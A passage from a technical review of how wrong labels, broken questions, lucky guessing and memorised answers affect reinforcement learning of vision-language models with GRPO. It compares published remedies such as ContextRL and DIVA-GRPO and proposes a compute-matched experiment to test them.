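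The levels alone would still rank a correct answer in the wrong format below a wrong answer in the right format. The method therefore adds a small score for the response's meaning, whatever its format. It standardises this score separately, so responses can get different advantages even if they all break the format.

The method also trains on varied prompt wordings. Across three sets of exam questions, changing the prompt's wording lowered the score of a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 2.3 points and raised the full method's score by 0.6. The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't isolate the effect of the new reward, because no run in the comparison adds the reward alone.

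### Wrong answers within the model's reach

Yang and colleagues used 800 mathematics problems to compare inactive wrong labels, which the model never produces, with active ones, which it sometimes produces. They also tested a correction method called online label refinement. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks; the untrained model scored 24.8.

| Share of labels wrong | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO | Active, with refinement |
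|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

At 50%, inactive and active labels look almost equally harmful in mathematics. On three tests of other subjects, however, the model scored 57.2 with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones. At 90%, active labels left the model worse at mathematics than it was before training.

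The refinement relies on a pattern that Yang and colleagues observed early in training. The model gets better at mislabelled problems too, because what it learns from correctly labelled ones carries over. The method works as follows:

1. For the first five passes through the data, the model trains on the recorded answers. The method notes the most common answer to each problem and its share of the rollouts.
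2. It fits a straight line to those shares. The slope must exceed a threshold, with 0.05 per pass working best in most of the tests.
3. The current most common answer must also be the one that has led most often in earlier passes.
4. If both conditions hold, that answer replaces the recorded one when the checker assigns rewards. Otherwise the recorded answer stays.

Suppose the triangle's answer is wrongly recorded as 50, and the correct answer, 40, appears in 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 of eight rollouts over five passes. The share of rollouts that give 40 rises with a slope of 0.075 per pass, so 40 replaces 50 as the recorded answer.

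But if all eight rollouts answer 40 from the first pass onwards, the slope is zero and the wrong label stays. The method therefore misses cases where the model always gives the same answer and is always marked wrong, which may be the clearest sign of a bad label. A rule that also accepted a consistently high share would catch these cases, but it would accept more of the model's consistent mistakes too.

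When half the labels were active and wrong, the most common answer was correct for over 90% of the problems the method selected and for less than 70% of the rest. Using the most common answer for every problem, without any recorded answers, gave an average of only 36.9, so even a half-wrong set of labels was worth keeping.

An older approach to noisy data keeps the examples with the smallest training loss, on the assumption that mislabelled examples are harder to fit. With half the labels active and wrong, this approach cut the average from 35.5 to 18.1. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the rollouts got the same reward, so the method was selecting questions that gave no training signal.

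### How much do wrong labels matter?

Some earlier studies suggested that wrong recorded answers matter little. One reported that a model trained only on wrong answers scored within five points of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined that study's data and found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and in other cases the checker had failed to match equivalent expressions.

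GPT-5 Pro was asked to list every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker and a second model then identified the recorded answers that matched one of these. This process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 samples found no mistakes by the second model.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these wrong answers than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. Rewarding it only for putting its answer in a box worked about as well as the wrong answers did. The wrong answers had come from this same model, so it could already produce them, and it earned about two and a half times as much reward from them as from correct ones. Rising reward during training is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct.

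Changing the algorithm didn't solve the problem. When half the labels were wrong, five variants, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, performed about as well as GRPO. They scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than GRPO trained on clean labels. DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, but an active wrong label produces groups with mixed rewards, so DAPO keeps them.

Zhu and Kang also tested natural errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples by hand. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because real mistakes follow patterns that artificial ones may lack. However, "destructive" is too strong a word for the effect at lower error rates. In the mathematics experiment, making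 10% of the labels wrong lowered scores by only about 1.5 points.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs and reversed every test result in some groups of rollouts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the score with accurate tests, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% reversed, the score was about two points lower than with accurate tests.

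Arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all of a group's results reverses the sign of its advantages, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average advantage is 0.8*A* − 0.2*A*, or 0.6*A*, which is weaker but still has the correct sign. A unanimous group stays unanimous when all its marks are reversed.

Errors in individual marks can make a uniform group look mixed. If a checker independently rejects each correct answer 10% of the time, 57% of groups with eight correct answers will receive mixed marks, and training will penalise the correct rollouts that were rejected. In Plesner and colleagues' tests, these errors did somewhat more damage than reversing the marks of whole groups, though the team ran most of these settings only once or twice.

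The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues introduced new random errors each time the model attempted a question, so a question marked wrongly on one pass would usually be marked correctly on the next. A wrong reference answer, however, causes the same mistake on every pass. Zhu and Kang's results are therefore the better guide to dataset errors, while Plesner and colleagues' results are the better guide to a checker that errs at random.

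### Wrong labels on images

In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong labels affect vision-language models. The models' main task was to find a described button or icon in a screenshot. The researchers trained them on 500 examples and created wrong labels by moving the target box to another part of the screen.

GRPO tolerated wrong labels fairly well. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 76.2% after training with half the labels wrong, compared with 82.2% with correct labels and 70.6% before training. Xu and colleagues suggest that zero advantages partly explain this. If every rollout clicks the right button, every click misses the misplaced box, so all the rollouts get the same reward and the bad label has no effect.

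For the first 800 of 1,000 steps, the method rewards the model for being uncertain about each token, which produces more varied rollouts. For the last 200, it rewards certainty.

| Model and task | Labels wrong | GRPO | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, screenshots | 0% | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, screenshots | 50% | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, screenshots | 100% | 71.0 | 75.8 |
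| Qwen2-VL-7B, screenshots | 50% | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, screenshots | 100% | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, screenshots | 50% | 32.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, pet breeds | 50% | 68.5 | 68.4 |

The method helped two of these models considerably at 50%, but it hurt the smallest one and had no effect on pet-breed recognition. It also produced a gain when every label was wrong. Those labels contain no correct targets, so some of the benefit must come from something other than learning from correct labels despite the bad ones.

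The method encourages more varied responses, which can restore a signal on a hard question with a correct label. But on a mislabelled question, more variety makes it more likely that one rollout will match the incorrect answer, which turns a harmless all-fail group into a misleading mixed one. The method has no way to detect wrong labels, so it can produce both effects.

### How multiple choice hides a broken question

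Suppose a question has four options and its image is missing. If the model guesses at random, all eight rollouts miss the recorded answer with probability 0.75⁸, or 10%. In the other 90% of groups, at least one rollout passes by luck. All eight almost never pass, so nearly all of these groups produce nonzero advantages.

These advantages look the same as those of a sound question with a pass rate of 25%. Training on the question repeatedly doesn't cancel the effect. If the recorded answer is C, every mixed group makes C more likely, until the model chooses C each time and the group becomes all-pass. The broken question then looks mastered, but the model has learned only the recorded letter. Saying that the question can't be answered gets no reward, so training also discourages the best available response.

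The defect is easier to see without the options. If the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10 and the model guesses evenly, only about a third of groups contain a lucky pass. If the answer is unrestricted, almost none would. Removing the options therefore turns many misleading groups into harmless ones in which every attempt fails, and it also helps to test for recall.

### What the audits found

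In *Puzzle Curriculum GRPO for Vision-Centric Reasoning*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 non-specialist questions from each of the MMStar, SEED-Bench and ColorBench benchmarks. Between 10 and 15 people answered them, with an extra option for questions that had no clear answer. Between 10% and 20% of the questions had faults, such as a wrong recorded answer, several reasonable answers or too little context.

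They then looked for a combination of models that could stand in for the human reviewers, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They removed a question unless at least two of these models agreed on the recorded answer. On the sampled questions, the human reviewers also chose 95% to 98% of the recorded answers that the models accepted.

The committee removed 21.7% of MMStar, 21.5% of SEED-Bench, 16.8% of ColorBench and 15.3% of MME. The first two figures are slightly above the range people found, so the committee probably removed some sound questions too. After the cleaning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMStar rose from 64.7% to 76.6%, which implies it had matched the recorded answer on only about 22% of the removed questions. Either wrong labels or hard questions would produce such a low figure.

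*MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark that combines text, images and audio, shows that an automatic filter can reject many valid questions. Annotators checked a sample of the questions its filter had rejected and judged 55.7% of the recorded answers correct. The released version includes 44 rejected questions that people restored. About 97.8% of its answerable questions have correct recorded answers, so careful checking can bring the error rate well below that of the older benchmarks.

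These are all benchmarks, which usually get more scrutiny than training data. None of the audits covers a multimodal training set, so the error rate in such sets is still unknown.

### Repairing, relabelling or removing

| Remedy | Most useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the checker | right answers in an unexpected form | it may start accepting wrong answers |
| Correct the data by hand | wrong answers and missing details | slow and expensive |
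| Relabel from the model's majority answer | wrong labels on problems the model can learn to solve | a consistent mistake becomes the label |
| Remove what a committee of models rejects | ambiguous or unanswerable questions | sound questions that are too hard for the committee disappear |
| Remove by pass rate | quickly clearing out unanimous groups | keeps lucky guesses and drops hard, sound questions |

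Repairing the checker should come first, because the trainer can re-mark stored rollouts without generating new ones. Hand correction is the best choice for a small, valuable dataset, and Zhu and Kang's database experiment shows how much it can help. Relabelling with the majority answer makes no sense for an unanswerable question, because that answer is only the model's most common guess.

Jeddi and colleagues avoid recorded answers in their own training. Their software cuts images into jigsaws, rotates them or hides a patch, and gets each puzzle's solution from the change it made. This removes labelling errors but limits training to skills such puzzles can exercise.

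Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-G1*, removed questions on a large scale. They gathered 46 visual reasoning datasets and kept only questions with answers that simple rules could check. They then applied two filters:

1. The first estimates how useful each question is to the others. It compares the parameter changes that different examples would cause, and drops questions whose changes point away from the rest.
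2. The second has the current model answer each question 16 times, and keeps those with a pass rate from 20% to 80%. It runs again before the next round of training.

Training on 40,000 randomly chosen questions gave an average of 53.9 over seven benchmarks, and the full method raised it to 57.8. This comparison changes both filters at once, so it doesn't show which one helped. It also doesn't show how many defective questions they removed. The first filter works from solutions the model wrote, so it can't directly detect a wrong recorded answer.

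Zha and colleagues drop hard questions even when some rollouts pass, because they observed that most of these passes came from faulty reasoning and that training on them did harm, although they give no figures. Lucky guessing would produce such passes.

But a pass-rate filter is poor at removing questions that the model answers correctly by luck. If a model guesses at random on an unanswerable question with four options, it gets at least 4 of 16 attempts right about 60% of the time, and the question stays in the training set. An unanswerable yes-or-no question has a 98% chance of staying. A sound open-ended question that the model solves in 10% of attempts has only a 7% chance.

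Raising the lower limit for multiple-choice questions would remove more guesses, and removing the options first would expose most guesses. Sound questions that fall below the limit are better set aside than deleted, because the model may be able to learn from them with just a hint or more training.

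## Can a training run tell the causes apart and treat each one?

A training run can narrow down why a group's advantages are zero, often from responses it has already generated. ContextRL and DIVA-GRPO are the multimodal systems that come closest to telling the causes apart and treating each one, but neither looks for every cause. ContextRL checks the reasoning and lets the model try again when a whole group fails. DIVA-GRPO makes easy questions harder and hard ones easier. Both treat a question with a wrong reference answer as a hard question, and neither tests for memorised answers. It is also unclear whether finding the cause is worth the computation.

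### ContextRL: a better-informed judge and a second attempt

Lu and colleagues started with about 250,000 questions and had Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they meant to train, answer each one four times. They dropped every question it got right all four times. They then had a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family solve the rest, and used its best solution that reached the recorded answer as the reference. The final set had about 29,000 questions, balanced between those the small model had got right zero, one, two or three times.

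Training on a question then works like this:

1. The small model writes eight rollouts, and the larger model judges each one against the image and the reference solution. It accepts a response only if the reasoning is logical, fits the image and leads to the right answer.
2. For each rejected response, the judge writes a mistake report, which lists what is wrong but leaves out the correct facts and the answer.
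3. If the judge accepts at least one response, GRPO trains on the group as usual.
4. If it rejects all eight, the small model tries again. Its input now includes a failed response and the report on it.
5. The method keeps a new response only if the judge accepts it and it doesn't mention the earlier attempt or the report.
6. The method deletes the failed response and the report from the input, so that the kept response answers the original question. It adds the kept responses to the eight failures and computes advantages for the combined group.
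7. It multiplies those advantages by a number λ between 0 and 1, because the new responses came from a different input and could destabilise training.

In the triangle question, a rollout that misreads 75 as 15 and answers 100 would get a report that it misread an angle, but the report would not include the correct value, 75. If two of the second attempts survive the filter, the combined group has two passes and eight failures. The passes get an advantage of +2 and the failures −0.5. If λ is 0.5, for example, these advantages become +1 and −0.25.

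One epoch (one pass through the data) produced about 230,000 first-stage responses, and the judge rejected 51% of them. Lu and colleagues identified 20,600 of the rejected responses as false positives, which is 8.9% of all responses and roughly 15% of those with a right answer. The second stage produced at least one usable response for 8.56% of the questions, or about 2,500. This share partly reflects how they built the dataset, since the model had failed about a quarter of the questions four times out of four.

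The reported "information gain" of about 17% is the sum of a percentage of responses and a percentage of questions, so it has no clear meaning.

The false-positive count is fairly reliable. A response counted only if a 235-billion-parameter model also rejected it, and people who read 1,000 of these responses found real errors in 95.8%. The paper doesn't measure how often the judge rejects sound reasoning, but it does test how much the reference solution helps. Given about 30,000 of these false positives, the 32-billion-parameter judge caught 46% with no reference, 50% with the recorded answer and 82% with the full solution. The comparison favours the full solution, because a judge with that solution had selected the responses. It is also a little worrying that the same model, with the same information, gave a different verdict on 18% of them.

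### Does ContextRL need both parts?

Across five perception benchmarks, ContextRL averaged 65.2, DAPO 64.7, GRPO 64.3 and the untrained model 59.3. Across six reasoning benchmarks, ContextRL averaged 62.4, DAPO 60.7, GRPO 58.2 and the untrained model 57.1.

The ablation used eight of these benchmarks. The table also includes averages for the untrained model, GRPO and DAPO on the same eight, calculated from the paper's separate scores.

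| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.8 |
| GRPO | 65.3 |
| DAPO | 66.2 |
| ContextRL without the second stage | 65.1 |
| ContextRL without the full solution for the judge | 64.7 |
| ContextRL without mistake reports | 66.4 |
| ContextRL without scaled advantages | 66.2 |
| ContextRL | 66.7 |

Neither half of the method beats plain GRPO on its own, but together they gain 1.4 points. That makes sense if a strict judge creates more groups in which every response fails, which only the second stage can recover, while a second stage with a weaker judge accepts flawed solutions. But the results appear to come from single runs, so differences of about a point could be noise.

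The mistake reports add only 0.3 points, so most of the second stage's benefit comes either from showing the model its failed answer and asking for another, or just from the extra attempts. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the second stage with eight more ordinary rollouts, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

DAPO, which doesn't diagnose any causes, is only half a point behind ContextRL on these eight benchmarks. ContextRL's lead is clearer on the full set of reasoning benchmarks, at 1.7 points.

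### What ContextRL leaves out

Dropping every question whose four trial responses are all correct saves computation, but it doesn't distinguish between questions the model has mastered, questions it has memorised and questions it solves by a reliable shortcut. It also removes some useful questions by chance, since a model with a 0.9 pass rate on a question has a 66% chance of answering it correctly four times in a row.

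A memorised answer can also survive into training, because the judge accepts any sound solution, including one written around a recalled answer.

Generating reference solutions with the larger model incidentally screens for wrong reference answers. If the triangle's answer is wrongly recorded as 50, the larger model will probably never reach it, so the question has no reference solution and presumably drops out. If the larger model does reach 50 by mistake, its faulty solution becomes the reference. The judge may then reject every correct response, and the model being trained may receive mistake reports that mark its sound reasoning as wrong.

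### DIVA-GRPO: changing the difficulty

Gao and colleagues give every question a difficulty score *D* from 1 to 9, starting at 5. After each round, they update it with

new *D* = old *D* + 4 × (0.5 − α)

where α is the share of correct rollouts over all versions of the question. The score can't leave the range from 1 to 9. If every rollout passes, *D* falls from 5 to 3 and then to 1. If every rollout fails, it rises to 7 and then 9, and if half pass, it stays put.

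The score decides which variants the model gets:

- An easy question gets reworded text along with a rotated, blurred or noisy image, or the method moves the question's text into the image.
- A question of medium difficulty gets reworded text only.
- A hard question gets one to three steps of a solution, which GPT-o3 wrote in advance.

The method then computes a local and a global advantage. The local advantage compares responses to the same version of the question, as in ordinary GRPO. The global advantage pools the responses to all versions, as in Share-GRPO.

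The method rescales the local and global advantages separately across the batch, so that neither dominates. It then gives more weight to correct answers on harder versions and to wrong answers on easier ones. If two versions differ by 4 points of difficulty, a correct answer counts 1.22 times as much on the harder one and 0.82 times as much on the easier one.

A last adjustment shrinks the advantages when the rewards in a group barely differ, for example when one response earned 0.1 for its format and the rest earned nothing. Adding only this adjustment to plain GRPO raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.2 to 62.2.

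### How much faster is DIVA-GRPO?

On those three benchmarks, the full method scored 66.1. Removing the variants and their associated pooling lowered the score to 61.6, while removing any other part lowered it by about two points. With newer models, DIVA-GRPO beat GRPO by 2.5 points (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 4.2 points (Qwen3-VL-8B) on a test of school science and mathematics. In the main comparison, a 7B model trained with DIVA-GRPO on Share-GRPO's data averaged 54.4 over six benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for the model trained with Share-GRPO. Most of the comparisons with GRPO used training questions from the same collection as one of the tests, which may inflate both methods' scores.

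Gao and colleagues also report that DIVA-GRPO matched GRPO's best score in 2.55 times fewer steps and 1.76 times less time, but these two figures come from different settings.

| Setting | Reduction in steps | Minutes per step | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 7.6 | – |
| One variant per question, same number of responses as GRPO | 1.90 times | 8.0 | 1.76 times |
| Three variants per question, same number of questions as GRPO | 2.55 times | 12.0 | 1.56 times |

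The setting with one variant is the fairer comparison and is also faster in practice. The times include generating the variants, which took about 32 minutes per 5,000 questions, but they don't account for the price of using GPT-o3.

### What DIVA-GRPO leaves out

Every variant keeps the original reference answer, so a model that has memorised the answer can still pass if it recognises the question. A wrong reference answer does more damage. Eight correct responses to the mislabelled triangle all fail, and after two rounds *D* reaches 9. The method then gives the model up to three solution steps, which may lead it towards the wrong answer.

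Even when the answer is correct, the strongest hints can leave little to solve. In one of the paper's examples, the model must pick the graph of a given equation. The second step finds the graph's lowest point, and the third names the graph that matches.

Gao and colleagues checked 1,000 rewritten questions and found that 98.8% were consistent with the originals. They checked the wording but not whether the recorded answers were correct. They also showed that accuracy generally falls on the harder variants. However, accuracy would fall whether the noise made the image harder to read or hid the information completely, and in the second case the method has created a defective question.

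*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* gives further evidence that a pass rate doesn't identify a cause. GPT-5.5 sorted failed responses by cause. Those that began with a misread image or missing knowledge were about as long as correct responses, and the error usually came early. Responses that failed in their reasoning were much longer. Encouraging longer reasoning on every question with a low pass rate would therefore waste effort on many of them.

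*VeriGate* (2026) has the same limitation. It scores individual reasoning steps only when every rollout in a group fails. This protects ordinary groups from a faulty step scorer, but if the recorded answer is wrong, the method ranks correct solutions against one another.

### When one remedy exposes another cause

Suppose two of eight rollouts guess the triangle's angle correctly from its shape and the other six are wrong. If a checker looks only at answers, each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73. If a judge rejects guesses, all eight rollouts fail and the group gives no training signal. Rejecting the guesses is correct, but the question now needs a different remedy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that removing false positives increases the share of all-fail groups.

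*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may be better not to reject flawed reasoning straight away. In its text-only experiments, 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts from three untrained models had flawed reasoning. Treating these rollouts as failures from the start improved the final results but slowed early progress, apparently because the flawed solutions had helped the model towards sound ones.

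Their method gives a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 0 to a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 to a wrong answer. A flawed solution then scores above the group's average when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below it when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. In the group with two guesses and six wrong answers, the guesses still get an advantage of +1.73. The method therefore keeps a signal on hard questions, but it also reinforces some bad reasoning for a while. This may do more harm with images, because the bad reasoning could be a habit of inventing what the picture shows.

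Other remedies interact too. For example, correcting a wrong reference answer can turn an all-fail group into an all-pass one, if the model's answers were right all along. So a run has to diagnose its groups again after each remedy.

### A practical order of tests

Generating rollouts is usually the most demanding part of training, so it makes sense to extract as much information as possible from stored responses before generating new ones. *SetGRPO* (2026) timed a GRPO run in which a training step took 82 seconds, including 48 for rollouts and 18 for grading. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) also found that generating rollouts was substantially more demanding than computing the update.

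| Order | Groups to test | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all unanimous groups | compare with the previous pass through the data | almost nothing |
| 2 | all-fail | mark the stored answers again with a more tolerant checker | one short check per response |
| 3 | all-fail | have several strong models answer the question, and have people review disputed cases | one call per model and question, plus people's time |
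| 4 | all-pass and mixed | judge the reasoning against the image | one call per group or per response |
| 5 | all-pass | change the image so that the answer changes | a new variant and eight rollouts |
| 6 | all-fail | try hints or more attempts | eight or more rollouts |

Comparing a group with the one from the previous pass removes many groups that were unanimous by luck. A question with a pass rate of 0.9 gives an all-pass group 43% of the time, but two all-pass groups in a row only 18.5% of the time if the pass rate stays the same.

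The next step is to test the checker, because every later test relies on its marks. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that eight responses from one model to one question tend to write the answer in the same form, so a checker that can't read that form can reject all eight. The paper finds that these shared errors are concentrated in complicated answer types, so those are the ones to check first.

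Questions need checking before anyone adds hints, and the check can start with the model's wrong answers. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) sort a text model's failures by whether its wrong answers agree. If the model fails a question at least 60% of the time and at least 80% of its wrong answers are the same, they call the failure "stubborn" and ask a stronger model for a solution that addresses that misconception. If the wrong answers vary, they ask for a complete, structured method instead.

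In an all-fail group of eight, at least seven answers must be identical to meet the 80% threshold. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reference answer is correct. That assumption isn't safe in a training run, so the run should check the reference answer before treating agreement as a sign of a misconception. Scattered answers are more typical of a question that is too hard or has no usable image.

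The reasoning test needs only one call per group if it uses a ranking like that of Jia and colleagues with the image added. Ding and colleagues kept the extra training time under 20% by training a small judge and running it alongside the rest of the system. They also found that many existing judges are too critical and reject correct solutions for things like unsimplified fractions. Such a judge would create false differences in all-pass groups, so people should check a sample of its rejections before using them in training.

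The test for memorised answers comes late because it needs new images and new rollouts. It is worth running only on a sample, unless the developer has too few questions to drop those that every rollout answers correctly.

### An invented batch of 1,000 groups

This example uses made-up figures to show how the tests work together. A batch has 1,000 groups of eight rollouts. Of these groups, 350 are all-pass, 250 are all-fail and 400 are mixed. Every unanimous group was also unanimous on the previous pass through the data.

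| After this step | All-pass | All-fail | Mixed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 350 | 250 | 400 | 0 |
| Marking failed answers again | 365 | 210 | 425 | 0 |
| Checking the questions | 375 | 165 | 435 | 25 |
| Judging the reasoning | 270 | 210 | 495 | 25 |
| Giving hints | 270 | 140 | 565 | 25 |

Re-marking the 2,000 responses in the all-fail groups shows that the checker had wrongly rejected answers in 40 groups. Of those groups, 15 are actually all-pass and 25 are mixed.

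Three strong models then answer the 210 questions that still fail (630 calls). People review the disputed questions and find that 45 are defective. They delete 25 and correct the reference answers of the other 20. With the corrected answers, ten of those 20 questions have all-pass groups and ten have mixed groups.

Next, a judge checks the reasoning in the accepted responses from the 375 all-pass and 435 mixed groups, using one call per group. Of the all-pass groups, 90 contain both sound and flawed reasoning and become mixed, while 15 contain only flawed reasoning and become all-fail. Another 30 groups move from mixed to all-fail because every accepted response in them has flawed reasoning. This brings the number of all-fail groups back up to 210, but the increase doesn't indicate a fault in the run.

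The developer draws a random sample of 50 from the 270 remaining all-pass groups and changes the images so that the correct answers change. Testing the model on these takes 400 rollouts. In ten groups, the model keeps giving the old answer, which suggests that it has memorised between about 30 and 90 of the 270. Testing them all would take 2,160 rollouts, more than a quarter of the number used for the whole batch. The developer could use fewer rollouts by retiring all 270 questions and not counting them as evidence of skill.

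Finally, the model gets eight attempts with hints at each of the 210 failed questions, or 1,680 rollouts in total. It produces correct, well-reasoned responses to 70 of the questions. The run leaves the other 140 for a later pass.

The share of mixed groups has risen from 40% to 56.5%, or 565 groups, but the general remedy of using new questions could have produced slightly more for the same money. The hints and the memory test used 2,080 extra rollouts. Those would have been enough for 260 more groups on new questions. At the original rate, 104 of them would be mixed, for a total of 504. The diagnosis also used 1,440 calls to large models to check questions and reasoning. If each call cost as much as a rollout, spending that money on new questions would add another 72 mixed groups, bringing the total to 576.

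So a better reason to diagnose causes than the number of mixed groups is that the diagnosed groups train the model on the right things. Without diagnosis, the 30 mixed groups in which only flawed reasoning had passed would have trained the model to repeat that reasoning. Only an experiment can show whether this matters enough to justify running the tests.

### A fair comparison at equal compute

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, show that a method can beat GRPO or lose to it depending on whether the runs are matched by updates, tokens or training time. They tested a method that scores each part of a solution by generating several continuations from it. On a small text model, it beat GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. It finished 14.3 points behind GRPO with the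 same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind with the same training time. Choosing questions with a predicted pass rate near one half did improve results at equal tokens, by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

A test of cause-specific treatment could follow the same approach, with five kinds of run:

| Run | What happens to unanimous groups | What the run is for |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with a retuned learning rate | nothing | a strong baseline |
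| GRPO, with more rollouts per question | nothing | the effect of extra attempts |
| General remedy | the trainer avoids or replaces them | the main rival |
| Cause-specific treatment | each gets the remedy its tests call for | the method under test |
| Shuffled treatment | the same remedies, given out at random | whether the diagnosis matters |

The shuffled run is the most important control. It uses the same hints, judge calls and altered images in the same amounts, but assigns them without using the test results. If it does as well as the cause-specific run, the remedies help but matching them to the diagnosed causes adds nothing. Singh and colleagues used a similar control when they compared their selected questions with a random selection from the same candidates. They also found that doubling GRPO's initial learning rate brought it within half a point of their selection method, so the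 baseline needs careful tuning. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) compares its method with GRPO given four times as many rollouts, which is a useful precedent for the second run.

The first version of the experiment should use diagrams drawn by software, so that the researchers know the cause of each problem. They could show the model some of the answers during earlier fine-tuning, record wrong answers for some questions, delete labels from some diagrams and include some sound questions that are too hard for the model. They could then count how often the tests find the right cause. A second version should use an ordinary training set, since real defects are likely to be harder to spot than planted ones.

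Each run would get the same budget of generated tokens in one comparison and of computing time in another. Both budgets have to include the judge, the models that check questions, making the variants and all discarded responses. *C-GRPO* (2026) does this for its own method by counting the 38,400 responses it uses for calibration. People's time should be listed separately, because the general remedy needs almost none.

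The main measure should be accuracy on new questions that can't be answered without the image. People, or a judge model not used in training, should also check the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers. Success shouldn't be judged by the share of mixed groups or the training reward.

One run of each kind wouldn't be enough. In *C-GRPO*, gaps of more than four points between methods were about as large as the uncertainty of a single run. The results in Singh and colleagues' main comparison imply that the difference between two methods varied by about 1.4 points across random seeds. With that much noise, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take nearly 20 pairs of runs, and a two-point difference about six. That is feasible for a small vision-language model but would take a lot of compute for a large one.

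The result could well depend on the data. With a large supply of clean, varied questions, the general remedy may work better, because replacing a bad question takes less work than finding out what is wrong with it. Diagnosis is more likely to work better when questions are scarce, when many reference answers are wrong, or when the model can often get the right answer without looking at the image.
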